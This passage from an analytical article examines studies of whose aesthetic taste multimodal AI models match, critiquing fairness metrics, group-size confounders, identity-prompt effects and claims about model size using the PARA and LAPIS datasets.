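| Group-specific shift, women | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

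"Positive" answers rise by 25 percentage points from the default when the prompt says "as a woman", but they rise by an average of 20 points across prompts that name a gender. Only 5 points are therefore specific to "woman". The other 20 could come from the role-playing or from the note in the template. Someone who compared only "as a woman" with the default might take the whole rise as evidence that the model stereotypes women as easily pleased.

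To measure departure from the stated ideal, one could replace the pooled distribution in the IFD formula with *D*. In this example the result is (0.30 + 0.50)/3 = 0.267, four times the IFD of 0.067. Czarnowska and colleagues include both kinds of comparison in their classification of fairness scores. A group's baseline can be the model's general performance or the original example without an inserted identity. They recommend choosing according to the question, and both numbers are useful here because they answer different questions.

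The split is arithmetic and doesn't by itself identify causes. If the default answers exactly match those under "as a man", and only "as a woman" changes anything, the formula still assigns half of the women's change to the common shift, because P̄ lies halfway between the values for the two cues. A more natural interpretation would be that the model's default viewer resembles the male viewer it simulates. A neutral cue such as "as a viewer" would help here because it keeps the role-playing but names no group. Applying the formula to each image separately would also help, because opposite changes on different images cancel in the totals, as they do in IFD.

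### Earth mover's distance for ordered answers

The answers "negative", "normal" and "positive" have an order, which Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores. Earth mover's distance takes it into account. If each distribution is a row of piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) use it in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, a study of identity prompts for judging text. For *K* ordered options,

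EMD(p, q) = Σ |(p₁ + … + p_k) − (q₁ + … + q_k)|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1.

They turn this into a similarity that runs from 0 to 1:

s(p, q) = 1 − EMD(p, q)/(K − 1).

If women's label for a photograph is "positive", the answer "normal" is one step away and has a similarity of 0.5, while "negative" is two steps away and has a similarity of 0. Jensen–Shannon divergence would treat both as complete mismatches.

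Earth mover's distance can also compare a model's answer with the whole distribution of ratings instead of a single group label. For the PARA photograph with 24 published scores (2 "negative", 13 "normal" and 9 "positive"), the similarity is 0.77 for a model that answers "normal", 0.65 for "positive" and 0.35 for "negative". "Positive" scores fairly high because many raters chose it, whereas a comparison with the majority label would count it as wrong.

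Averages can hide such differences. Occhipinti and colleagues give an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a comment was on a five-point scale. The men all chose the second or third point. Two women chose the first point, one the third and one the fifth. Both groups have the same average, but the earth mover's distance between them is 1, the same as if every rating had moved by one point. Chen and colleagues used this measure to compare the aesthetic scores of demographic groups.

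The formula assumes that the step from "negative" to "normal" is as large as the step from "normal" to "positive". It doesn't fit the empathy task because emotions have no agreed order, although a researcher could specify a distance between each pair of emotions. If the calculation uses totals over the dataset, two judges can disagree on every image and still get a perfect score.

A model that gives a single answer can never fully match a group whose members disagree, so the best possible similarity for the PARA photograph is 0.77. A group with more internal disagreement will tend to look further from the model for that reason alone. Occhipinti and colleagues instead use the probability that a model assigns to each option, but they note that spread-out predictions then tend to score better against spread-out ratings. They therefore repeat their comparisons with equal numbers of raters per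 group and check whether the model's most likely answer is the group's most common one.

### Change against a fixed human reference

To find out whether an identity cue brings a model closer to a group, one can compare both sets of answers with the same people's ratings. The **paired change** for a group *g* is

Δ(g) = s(answers under g's cue, labels of g) − s(default answers, labels of g).

Here *s* can be any measure of similarity, including the percentage of matches. If a model's default answers match 50% of men's labels and its answers "as a man" match 58%, the paired change for men is +0.08. Occhipinti and colleagues calculate this difference for each text, using earth mover's distance. Li and colleagues report it for gender on the empathy task.

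Looking only at which group ranks first can wrongly suggest that a model moved toward that group's taste. Suppose default answers match 60% of women's labels and 58% of men's, while answers under the corresponding gender cues match 50% and 55%. The best-matched group switches from women to men, but the paired changes are −0.10 for women and −0.03 for men, so stating either gender reduced agreement with that group's labels. Subtracting the women's change from the men's gives men an advantage of 0.07, which does not show that both changes are negative.

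Unlike IFD and NRD, the paired change has a sign, so random differences between two runs tend to cancel instead of adding up. It also reduces the problem of unequal group sizes, since unreliable labels lower both terms. If 20% of a group's labels are wrong, with errors split evenly between the other two options, true match rates of 50% and 60% appear as 45% and 52%. These errors shrink the gain from 0.10 to 0.07 but don't create a false one. Errors that favor a particular answer can create a false gain, for example if a small group's labels are too often extreme and the cue makes the model's answers more extreme.

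The measure counts only changes that create a match (useful) or remove one (harmful). Suppose that on 1,000 photographs a cue turns 80 mismatches into matches and 50 matches into mismatches. The paired change is +0.03, with a standard error of about 0.011, although at least 130 answers have changed. A very responsive model can have a paired change near zero because useful and harmful changes offset each other, and changes from one wrong answer to another don't count.

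A positive paired change still doesn't prove that the model knows anything about the group, because the common shift can produce it. If a model's default answers are harsher than most people's, any cue that makes it more generous will improve its agreement with everyone. Checking each set of answers against both groups' labels would reveal this. Here is an invented example:

| Answers | Match men's labels | Match women's labels |
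|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 52% |
| "As a man" | 60% | 62% |
| "As a woman" | 59% | 63% |

The paired changes in agreement, +0.10 for men and +0.11 for women, are weak evidence of personalization, because naming the right gender instead of the wrong one adds only one percentage point for either group. For example, answering "as a woman" improves agreement with men's labels by 0.09, nearly as much as answering "as a man".

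Even that one point could reflect a uniform gap, such as slightly higher ratings for every picture under one cue, rather than knowledge of which pictures each group prefers. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad tested for this on LAPIS by correlating the predicted and real gaps between viewers with different levels of interest in art. The correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.03 when they removed each pair of groups' average gap.

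## Whose taste models match when no identity is stated

Most models' default answers on PARA's photographs matched women's labels more closely than men's. For each task, Li and colleagues counted how many of the 19 models came closest to each group. The table shows the group with the highest count.

| Task | Gender | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic perception | women, 17 models | 22–25, 12 models | technical secondary school, 7 models |
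| Aesthetic assessment | women, 17 models | 22–25, 17 models | university, 17 models |
| Aesthetic empathy | women, 17 models | 18–21, 8 models | junior high school, 7 models |

The two exceptions in assessment are Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-4V-9B, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Both models' judgments came closest to those of men, people aged 30 to 34, and people whose education ended with senior high school. Li and colleagues don't name the exceptions on the other tasks.

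Outside assessment, the education results are close to what chance would produce. If each of 19 models were matched to one of five education groups at random, some group would come first for seven or more models about a third of the time. For age in the empathy task, random matching would put some age group first for eight or more models about 12% of the time. In perception, at least five models came closest to university graduates, so technical secondary school leads by two models at most. PARA's quality and aesthetics scores are very highly correlated, so if the models shared the taste of university graduates, one would expect that group to lead in perception as well as in assessment.

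Li and colleagues compared the models separately with women, with 22- to 25-year-olds and with university graduates, and give no result for people who belong to all three groups. They nonetheless describe the assessment result as alignment with a single group, women aged 22 to 25 with a university education. The three findings may also overlap, because a young woman with a degree contributes to the labels for all three groups.

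These models were all released in 2025 or earlier, and there don't seem to be comparable results for models released in 2026. Even the 2026 audit by Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad used a model from 2024.

### Default results for artworks

For LAPIS, Li and colleagues report which education group and region each of seven models is closest to. The numbers are most likely plain similarities, although the table labels them alignment scores.

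| Model | Closest education group | Closest region |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-2B | bachelor's (0.815) | Europe (0.760) |
| InternVL2.5-4B | bachelor's (0.686) | Europe (0.706) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | doctorate (0.595) | Oceania (0.638) |
| InternVL2.5-26B | bachelor's (0.696) | Europe (0.726) |
| InternVL2.5-38B | bachelor's (0.818) | Europe (0.838) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | primary (0.629) | Oceania (0.635) |
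| Q-Insight | bachelor's (0.724) | Europe (0.757) |

On LAPIS, five of the seven models came closest to people with bachelor's degrees, and the same five came closest to Europeans. Li and colleagues conclude that these results match those on PARA. Their conclusion is reasonable for education, but they don't report the closest gender or age group on LAPIS, so the finding about women is based only on PARA.

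The two exceptions are probably weak evidence about taste. People with doctorates and people with only primary education supply very few of the ratings. "Oceania" seems to mean Australians, the only nationality from that region in Chen and colleagues' list for LAPIS, while 25 of the 44 listed nationalities are European. The exceptions also have the lowest similarities in the table, which is roughly what the group-size problem would produce. If a model has learned the general consensus poorly, it gains less from the reliable labels of large groups, so it can end up closest to a small group by accident.

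The comparison may use different artworks for each education group, since most artworks have no label from the primary-education group. If the artworks that group labeled happen to be easy to judge, every model will look closer to it. Comparing education groups only on artworks with labels from both would remove this problem.

Q-Insight is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training to score images. That training changed the closest education group from primary education to bachelor's degrees and the closest region from Oceania to Europe, and the top similarities rose by about 0.1. But the training may simply have made the model better at predicting the consensus, which would favor the largest groups without changing which group's taste the model is biased toward.

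### What the counts leave out

A model counts as "closest to women" whether it agrees with women 20 percentage points more than with men or 0.02 points more. Li and colleagues show the PARA similarities only in radar charts, without uncertainty intervals.

The choice of photographs adds little uncertainty to the gap between a model's match rates with women's and men's labels. If those labels differ on 5,000 of the 31,220 photographs, the gap has a standard error of at most √5,000/31,220, or about 0.2 percentage points. The choice of raters matters more, since only 438 people supplied all the labels and another 438 might have produced a different gap. Resampling the raters rather than the photographs would measure this uncertainty.

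If you tossed 19 fair coins, 17 or more would land on the same side about seven times in 10,000, but the 19 models aren't independent as coin tosses are. Ten of them come from three families (six sizes of InternVL2.5, two of Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of LLaVA). GPT-4o, both Qwen models and InternVL2.5-26B also share the same closest gender, age and education groups on every task. More importantly, all 19 models are compared with the same labels, so a chance pattern in the labels affects all of them.

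An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose women and men have identical taste, and 16 women and 10 men rate each photograph. Their labels differ on 5,000 photographs purely by chance, mostly where the true average lies near a cut between two labels. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of the women's and men's averages, the women's label is the one a very large poll would give in a proportion of about

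½ + (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / (2√(*s*₁² + *s*₂²))

of these cases. For 16 and 10 raters, this comes to 58%. Now take a model that sides with the large poll's label on only 60% of the 5,000 photographs. It will match women better than men about 99 times in 100, so a group of 19 such models would nearly all come out closest to women. The average gap would be half a percentage point, and it would reflect only the number of raters. With 10 women and 16 men, nearly all the models would come out closest to men.

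Without the real group sizes, the published results can't show whether this explains the count of 17. There is some reason to suspect that it does, because the most consistent default result is for gender, the trait on which the human raters differ least. Chen and colleagues compared each PARA group's scores with everyone else's using earth mover's distance, and found the smallest distances for gender.

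Group size alone doesn't easily explain Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-4V. On the assessment task, all 19 models fall into only two of the 50 possible combinations of gender, age band and education level. If models varied separately in how well they matched each trait, some mixtures would be likely, such as women and senior high school. A single difference between the models could explain the split, and an obvious candidate is how often they answer "positive".

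Suppose women's labels are 30% "positive", 60% "normal" and 10% "negative", and men's are 40%, 50% and 10%. Two models then answer without looking at the pictures:

| Model's answers | Match with women | Match with men |
|---|---|---|
| 30% "positive", 70% "normal" | 51% | 47% |
| 70% "positive", 30% "normal" | 39% | 43% |

The first model's ratings are closer to women's and the second's are closer to men's, although neither model has any taste. If 22- to 25-year-olds and university graduates also use "normal" more than other groups, the first model will match all three groups best. These percentages are invented, but real models do use rating scales differently from people. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad found that Qwen2-VL-7B, rating images under the profiles of real raters, gave its most common score 34 to 56% of the time, compared with 5 to 30% for people. Most of its scores were also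 above the human average. Adjusting its scores with a curve fitted to human ratings of other images cut the error in predicting an image's average rating by 42 to 66%, so much of its disagreement with people came from how it used the scale rather than from which pictures it rated highest.

One could check for this by calculating how often a model's answers would match each group's if the same answers were shuffled randomly among the pictures. Subtracting that rate from the real match rate shows whether the model agrees with the group about particular pictures.

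### Confounders in a larger comparison of text ratings

In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) examined similar problems in ratings of offensive language. They combined five datasets containing 219,359 ratings of online posts and comments, and asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate the same texts without mentioning any identity. They then correlated each model's ratings with the average ratings given by women, men and several ethnic groups.

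Both models' judgments matched women's more closely in four datasets and men's more closely in the fifth. But when Alipour and colleagues resampled the ratings 1,000 times, only two of the five gender gaps were clearly different from zero, and those two pointed in opposite directions. GPT-4o mini's correlations were 0.46 with women and 0.44 with men in one of those two datasets, and 0.56 with women and 0.59 with men in the other. Counting the closest group in each dataset would therefore make the models' match with women look more consistent than it is. PARA is also a single dataset, and the direction of its gender gap might not hold in another.

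The gap between Black and White raters was more consistent. When ratings were averaged, both models agreed less with Black raters than with White raters in all five datasets. With majority votes, some of these gaps shrank or became uncertain, and in one dataset Gemini's correlation was slightly higher with Black raters (0.85 against 0.84). How ratings are combined can therefore affect which group appears closest to a model, and Li and colleagues don't say how they combined theirs.

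Alipour and colleagues also tried to explain when a model's rating exactly matches one person's. A logistic regression using only the dataset and the person's gender and ethnicity had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, meaning that it explained very little. They then added the rating the person gave and measures of three possible confounders:

- **Difficulty** is how widely people's ratings of a text are spread. An increase of two standard deviations multiplied the odds of a match by 0.17.
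- **Sensitivity** is how offensive a person finds a text compared with the other people who rated it. The same increase multiplied the odds by 1.6.
- **Agreement within the group** is how close a person's rating is to the average of their gender or ethnic group. The same increase multiplied the odds by 1.2 for gender and 1.3 for ethnicity.

The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213. Being a woman rather than a man multiplied the odds by 0.96. The small demographic effects remained, and the effect of gender grew slightly.

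Part of this improvement arises because Alipour and colleagues calculated all three measures from the same ratings that the models had to match. When nearly everyone gives a text the same rating, any model that has learned the consensus will match nearly everyone. The person's own rating also had one of the largest coefficients, so the rise in pseudo-R² isn't due to the three confounders alone. The regression still gives good reason to measure these confounders before attributing a gap to demographics.

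All three could affect image judgments, but not equally. Difficulty matters when groups rate different items. Both women and men probably rated most PARA photographs, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the gender result. It could affect results for smaller groups, because Yang and colleagues divided PARA into 446 sessions and the average rater saw only about 6% of the photographs. It could affect the smallest education groups in LAPIS even more.

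Alipour and colleagues expected people who are sensitive to offensive content to match language models more often, because developers train the models to discourage such content. In image rating, the counterpart to sensitivity is how harshly or generously a person scores, which is one of the few lasting differences between raters that researchers have measured in PARA and LAPIS. A model that rates most pictures highly would match generous raters more often.

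Agreement within a group affects how reliable its label is. If women agree with each other more than men do, ten women will produce a more reliable label than ten men, and models will look closer to women. Drawing equal numbers of raters from each group would not remove this advantage. One would also have to estimate how reliable each group's labels are and how much of the gap the difference in reliability explains.

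### The LAION-Aesthetics audit

A default skew that survived all these checks would still need an explanation. Li and colleagues suggest uneven training data or model architecture, but they test neither. The best-documented case of one-sided aesthetic training data is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which Taylor and colleagues audited. This small network predicts a score from 1 to 10 for an image, using a numerical summary of the image from CLIP, a model that links images and text.

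Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's human scores through code repositories, documentation and an unlisted YouTube video by its creator, Christoph Schuhmann. He had trained it on three collections:

| Collection | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530, mostly photographs | members of an English-language photo contest site, 2002–2012 | 210 |
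| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. According to its documentation, the raters probably live mostly in the United States and Europe, and their taste leans toward fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. AVA's voters judged how good a photograph was for a contest theme, while raters for the other two collections gave an overall opinion of a single image. Schuhmann chose the network's design by looking at its results, and weighted the three collections equally because that suited his own taste.

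Taylor and colleagues scored two large art collections to find out which kinds of art the predictor rates highly. In WikiArt, cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of the 81,444 images but 73% of those scoring at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. No abstract painting scored 6 or higher.

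Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, the predictor scored only 177 at 6.5 or higher. These included many European and American paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, of which 32 were by Hokusai and 23 by Hiroshige. None came from the museum's African, ancient American and Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian departments. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect western taste, with a partial exception for Japanese prints, which western artists have long admired.

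The type of object could explain part of the museum result, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. The predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures, and many of the museum's African and ancient American works are objects rather than pictures. The department of European sculpture and decorative arts did almost as badly, with one of its 37,709 images above the threshold and a median score of 4.72, compared with 4.71 for the department of African, ancient American and Oceanian art. Comparing paintings with paintings and sculptures with sculptures would separate the effect of western origin from the effect of object type.

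The predictor's scores determine what goes into the training sets. LAION, the nonprofit that Schuhmann founded, applied the predictor to LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion image links with captions. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Twenty-five websites supplied 52% of the stricter set and 36% of the looser one, and many of the 25 are sites where artists and photographers share or sell their work. The stricter set overrepresented captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians and underrepresented those mentioning Jews or Muslims.

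### From training data to a default skew

The audit shows who rated the images, which images the predictor scores highly and how the filter changes a dataset. It doesn't show that the raters caused the predictor's preferences, because nobody trained the same predictor on other people's ratings and compared the results. Taylor and colleagues suggest, for example, that the predictor may favor realism because a large share of its training data is photographs. That is plausible, but CLIP's summaries of the images could also contribute.

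The connection to multimodal judges is even weaker. The filtered images were used to train image generators, and there is no evidence that they shaped the default answers of the models in AesBiasBench. The audit also doesn't predict the skew that Li and colleagues report. It covers the raters' language, interests and probable location, but not their gender. Taylor and colleagues describe the predictor as reproducing a male gaze. If multimodal models had inherited that taste, one might expect them to match men's labels better, although a model could prefer pictures of women without matching men's ratings more closely.

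Preference ratings collected for newer models are another possible source. *HPSv3* (2025), which presents a model that scores generated images by human preference, reports that 56% of its annotators were women and 89% were between 18 and 40, with the largest group (39%) aged 21 to 30. These annotators resemble the groups that most AesBiasBench models match in gender and age, but *HPSv3* appeared after those models, so its ratings can't have caused their answers. The example shows only that a developer can easily end up with raters who are mostly young and slightly more often women than men. Later models trained on such ratings might acquire the raters' taste.

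Experiments by Chen and colleagues come closest to testing whether the mix of raters matters. When they left one gender out of the training data, their scoring models still predicted that gender's average scores well. The predictions were worse when they left out some education levels or people with a lot of experience in art or photography. Leaving out an entire gender is far more extreme than a 56 to 44 split, so the results suggest that a modest imbalance between women and men among the raters would produce only a small gender skew. These were small specialized models, though, and multimodal models also learn from captions and other text about pictures.

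## What changes when an identity is stated

With an identity cue in the prompt, most models stayed closest to women on two of the three tasks, but nearly all came closest to men on the third. The table compares Li and colleagues' results for PARA's photographs with and without the cue. Each cell names the group that was closest for the largest number of the 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Task | Trait | Default prompt | Identity prompts |
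|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | gender | women, 17 | women, 15 |
| | age | 22–25, 12 | 22–25, 10 |
| | education | technical secondary school, 7 | junior high school, 7 |
| Assessment | gender | women, 17 | women, 14 |
| | age | 22–25, 17 | 22–25, 15 |
| | education | university, 17 | university, 10 |
| Empathy | gender | women, 17 | men, 17 |
| | age | 18–21, 8 | 30–34, 8 |
| | education | junior high school, 7 | university, 6 |

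On assessment, the models became less uniform when prompts stated an identity. Li and colleagues list nine models that were closest to women, 22- to 25-year-olds and university graduates under these prompts, down from 17 under default prompts.

The result for gender reversed on the empathy task. Only two of the 19 models were closest to men by default, and only two were closest to women once an identity was stated, so at least 15 must have switched from women to men. Four that switched (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 Vision, Phi-3.5-Vision and mPLUG-Owl3) kept the same closest age and education groups.

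Unequal group sizes might explain why women lead by default, but they can't easily explain why men lead when an identity is stated. Both columns use the same human labels, so a group with more reliable labels has much the same advantage in each. Random changes in the answers don't explain the switch either, because they would shrink women's lead without turning it into a lead for men.

### What "closest to men" means here

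Identity prompts produce two sets of answers per model instead of one. The obvious procedure is to compare the "as a man" answers with men's labels and the "as a woman" answers with women's labels. If Li and colleagues did this, "closest to men" means that the model imitates men more accurately than it imitates women. It doesn't mean that a woman who states her gender gets answers that fit men's taste. Testing that would require comparing the "as a woman" answers with men's labels, which the paper doesn't report.

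The paper also leaves some doubt about which model answers were compared with which human labels. Its formula compares the model's outputs "for images from groups *g* and *h*", but the photographs don't belong to groups. Read literally, the formula compares two sets of model answers and uses no human ratings. The method diagram does include human labels, and the caption of the table that breaks down the reversal refers to the preferences of male and female annotators "respectively". This wording suggests that Li and colleagues compared the answers from each gender prompt with the labels from annotators of that gender. It would also fit if they pooled the answers from both prompts and compared the pool with each group's labels.

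### How much agreement rose or fell

For 15 of the models, Li and colleagues report how agreement with each gender's labels on the empathy task changed when the prompt stated a gender. They don't explain why InternVL2.5-38B, Mono-InternVL and the two LLaVA models are missing.

| Model | Change for men | Change for women | Men's change minus women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.027 | −0.378 | 0.405 |
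| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.118 | −0.117 | 0.235 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | +0.019 | −0.197 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4o | +0.040 | −0.075 | 0.114 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | +0.022 | −0.024 | 0.046 |
| GLM-4V-9B | −0.074 | −0.102 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | −0.054 | −0.075 | 0.021 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | −0.011 | −0.029 | 0.018 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | −0.005 | −0.023 | 0.018 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | −0.016 | −0.032 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +0.033 | +0.020 | 0.013 |
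| InternVL2.5-8B | −0.001 | −0.013 | 0.012 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | +0.009 | −0.002 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | +0.007 | −0.002 | 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.029 | +0.020 | 0.009 |

The last column is positive for every model, mostly because agreement with women fell. It fell in 13 models, while agreement with men rose in only nine. On average, agreement rose by 0.010 for men and fell by 0.069 for women, so the fall for women accounts for almost nine-tenths of the difference. In six models, agreement fell for both genders, but less for men. Li and colleagues write that most models show "a greater increase in similarity to male preferences", which is a misleading description of those six.

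If the changes do pair each cue with its own group's labels, a woman using one of those 13 models would get answers closer to other women's by not mentioning her gender. For some models the cost of mentioning it is negligible. For Gemini it is enormous, since 0.378 corresponds to 38 photographs in every 100 if similarity is simply the share of matching answers. (If Li and colleagues used natural logarithms in their similarity score, all the underlying changes are about 44% larger.)

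The two changes differ by less than 0.02 in eight of the 15 models, but for some of these that was enough to reverse the order. Llama 3.2 Vision was closest to women by default and closest to men under identity prompts, although its two changes differ by less than 0.01, so its default lead for women must have been smaller than that. By the same reasoning, the leads for Phi-3.5-Vision and mPLUG-Owl3 were below 0.02. All three models went from agreeing very slightly more with women to agreeing very slightly more with men, and each adds as much to the count of 17 as Gemini would.

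The large values are also irregular. InternVL2.5-2B lost 0.197 on women, while the next smaller and next larger models in its series lost 0.024 and 0.002. A drop in only one model on one prompt could have a mundane cause, such as the model declining to answer some questions or giving the same emotion for nearly every picture. Li and colleagues don't publish the number of invalid answers or how often each model chose each emotion, so readers can't rule this out from the table alone.

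### Sensitivity to men or a poor imitation of women

Li and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive to male identity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet best supports this conclusion, because stating that the viewer is a man raised its agreement with men's labels by 0.118, a gain about as large as the loss for women.

A change in agreement gives only a lower limit on how many answers changed, so "sensitivity" is the wrong word for most of the other models. Gemini must have changed its answer on at least 38% of the photographs when answering as a woman and at least 3% when answering as a man. The lower limit is higher for the female cue in ten of the 15 models. The male cue could still have changed more answers, and counting the changed answers under each cue would show whether it did.

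A better explanation for the losses is that models describe women badly when they answer "as a woman". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, suggest how this could happen. People rarely state their identity when they write online. When a phrase such as "a woman" appears, the writer may well be someone else describing women, so a model trained on this text may produce an outsider's idea of them.

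Wang and colleagues compared the answers of four language models from 2023 with those of 3,200 people. Some people answered as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. On questions where identity was relevant, such as immigration, the models' answers "as a woman" were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to women's own answers in 26 of 48 comparisons. The effect disappeared in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a phrase was toxic, because stating an identity hardly changed the models' answers. Choosing one of eight emotions, as models do in AesBiasBench, is more like these constrained tasks. The study therefore supports the idea that models given an identity answer as outsiders imagine the group would, but it doesn't show that this happens in AesBiasBench.

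A third possibility is that both cues shift a model's answers in the same direction. If each cue makes the model choose "contentment" more often, and men in PARA chose it more often than women did, the model's agreement will shift toward men even if it gives identical answers under both cues.

A common shift is very unlikely to explain Gemini's difference of 0.405. Where women's and men's labels are the same, identical answers gain or lose equally with both groups. The difference would therefore have to come from photographs with different labels, and each of those can add at most two matches to it, by losing one with women and gaining one with men. The labels would have to differ on at least a fifth of all photographs, and Gemini would have to move from the women's label to the men's on nearly every one of them. The same calculation makes it unlikely that Li and colleagues pooled the answers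 from both prompts. For the eight models with differences under 0.02, a common shift remains a good explanation.

Comparing each set of answers with the other gender's labels too would distinguish these readings. If the "as a man" answers match women's labels better than the "as a woman" answers do, the imitation of women is at fault. If agreement with women's labels falls by the same amount under both cues, the shift common to both is responsible. Li and colleagues already have the answers needed for this comparison.

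### Which viewers Claude associated with fear

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of identity on emotion with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered "fear" more often when the prompt described the viewer as a woman, as younger or as less educated. Their chart shows each group's share of the "fear" answers for each type of image, but not the number of answers, so a large difference between groups could come from a few pictures.

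The gender difference matches findings from other research on text. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) reports that language models often attribute sadness and fear to women, and anger and pride to men. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), models that answered as people of various nationalities predicted more sadness and fear when the description also included "female", and more anger and disgust when it included "male". Claude's pattern therefore probably comes from a general association in language and has little to do with photographs.

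The age difference is less consistent across studies. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) asked 17 newer models, including Claude Opus 5, to rate 900 images as a young, middle-aged or older adult. Across about 15,000 pairs of answers, "fear" appeared 184 more times for the older adult than for the young one, and "sadness" 271 more times. Li and colleagues found fear associated with youth, but their oldest group is only 35 to 40, so both results could hold if models associate fear with both the very young and the old.

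PARA's emotion ratings would show whether women really chose fear more often than men, but Li and colleagues don't report this. They suggest balancing the training data by adding examples of fear from the other groups, which would make a model less accurate if the difference is real. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad write that the benchmark shows that identity information shifts judgments, but does not establish whether the shifts match differences between real groups.

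The fear finding might also explain part of Claude's loss of agreement with women. When Claude, answering as a woman, labels a photograph "fear" that women labeled "awe", it loses a match it might have had by default. Sorting the lost matches by emotion would show how much of the 0.117 loss comes from "fear" answers.

### Identity prompts on artworks

Li and colleagues tested seven models on the assessment task using LAPIS, and report which education group and region each model came closest to when the prompt stated an identity.

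| Model | Closest education group | Closest region |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-2B | bachelor's (0.808) | Europe (0.747) |
| InternVL2.5-4B | master's (0.698) | Oceania (0.713) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | master's (0.595) | Oceania (0.651) |
| InternVL2.5-26B | master's (0.726) | Europe (0.753) |
| InternVL2.5-38B | bachelor's (0.793) | Europe (0.823) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | primary (0.697) | Oceania (0.623) |
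| Q-Insight | secondary (0.752) | Europe (0.803) |

Li and colleagues conclude that the shifts are small and the same dominant groups remain, which is true of regions but not of education. The closest region changed only for InternVL2.5-4B, from Europe to Oceania, and Europe was still the closest for four of the seven models. The closest education group changed for four models. Five models had been closest to people with bachelor's degrees, but only two still were, and more models were now closest to people with master's degrees than to any other group.

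The cue's effect on agreement is clearest in the nine cases, three for education and six for region, where a model kept the same closest group. Naming that group raised agreement with it in four cases and lowered it in five, with changes between −0.025 and +0.068. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and people with only primary education, the group with the fewest labels.

These results don't show whether the empathy reversal would recur with other raters. LAPIS has no emotion labels, and Li and colleagues don't report agreement by gender for that dataset, even on the assessment task. Their statement that the findings generalize across datasets therefore can't apply to the switch from women to men, which was observed only with the 438 raters in PARA.

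### Whether larger models are less biased

Li and colleagues also conclude that stereotype bias declines as models get larger. Their main evidence is the InternVL2.5 series, where the number in each name is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters. On PARA, they found that IFD fell at every step from 1B to 38B, but they show this only in a chart. They give exact scores for LAPIS:

| Score | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B | 38B |
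|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 0.465 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.286 | 0.202 |
| NRD, gender | 0.648 | 0.303 | 0.318 | 0.225 | 0.468 |
| NRD, age | 0.530 | 0.154 | 0.076 | 0.126 | 0.336 |
| NRD, region | 0.465 | 0.169 | 0.152 | 0.141 | 0.299 |
| NRD, education | 0.509 | 0.226 | 0.135 | 0.204 | 0.484 |

IFD fell by more than half, but NRD did not fall steadily for any trait. All four NRD scores more than doubled from the 26B model to the 38B model, which also scored higher than the 4B model on each. Li and colleagues nonetheless conclude that larger models have lower IFD and NRD.

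The 38B model may have made opposite changes on different types of image, which cancel out in IFD but not in NRD. Or it may have answered "negative" very rarely and mostly under one cue, which would also raise NRD. A table of answer counts would show which explanation is right.

Agreement with people doesn't grow steadily with model size either, although Li and colleagues say in their abstract that larger models align more closely with human preferences. Under the default prompt on LAPIS, the 2B and 38B models each matched their closest education group about equally well, while the 8B model did much worse.

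The series doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in their components and training. In *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that they combined a component that processes images with an existing language model. The language models alternate between two families, InternLM2.5 and Qwen2.5. The image component has 0.3 billion parameters in the four smallest models and 5.5 billion in the larger ones. In the final stage of training, the 1B and 2B models went through the data four times, the 4B model twice, and the others once. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models may be fairer because they learn from broader and more balanced data. That can't be true of this stage, where every size used the same data mixture, though the language models may have learned from different text beforehand.

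Li and colleagues say that other families show the same trend, but the only other series with more than one size among their 19 models is Qwen2.5-VL, with a 3B and a 7B model. Models of similar size can differ just as much. On LAPIS, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an IFD of 1.152, more than three times that of InternVL2.5-8B. Q-Insight, which is the same Qwen model with extra training, has an IFD of 0.616, so the training nearly halved the score without adding parameters.

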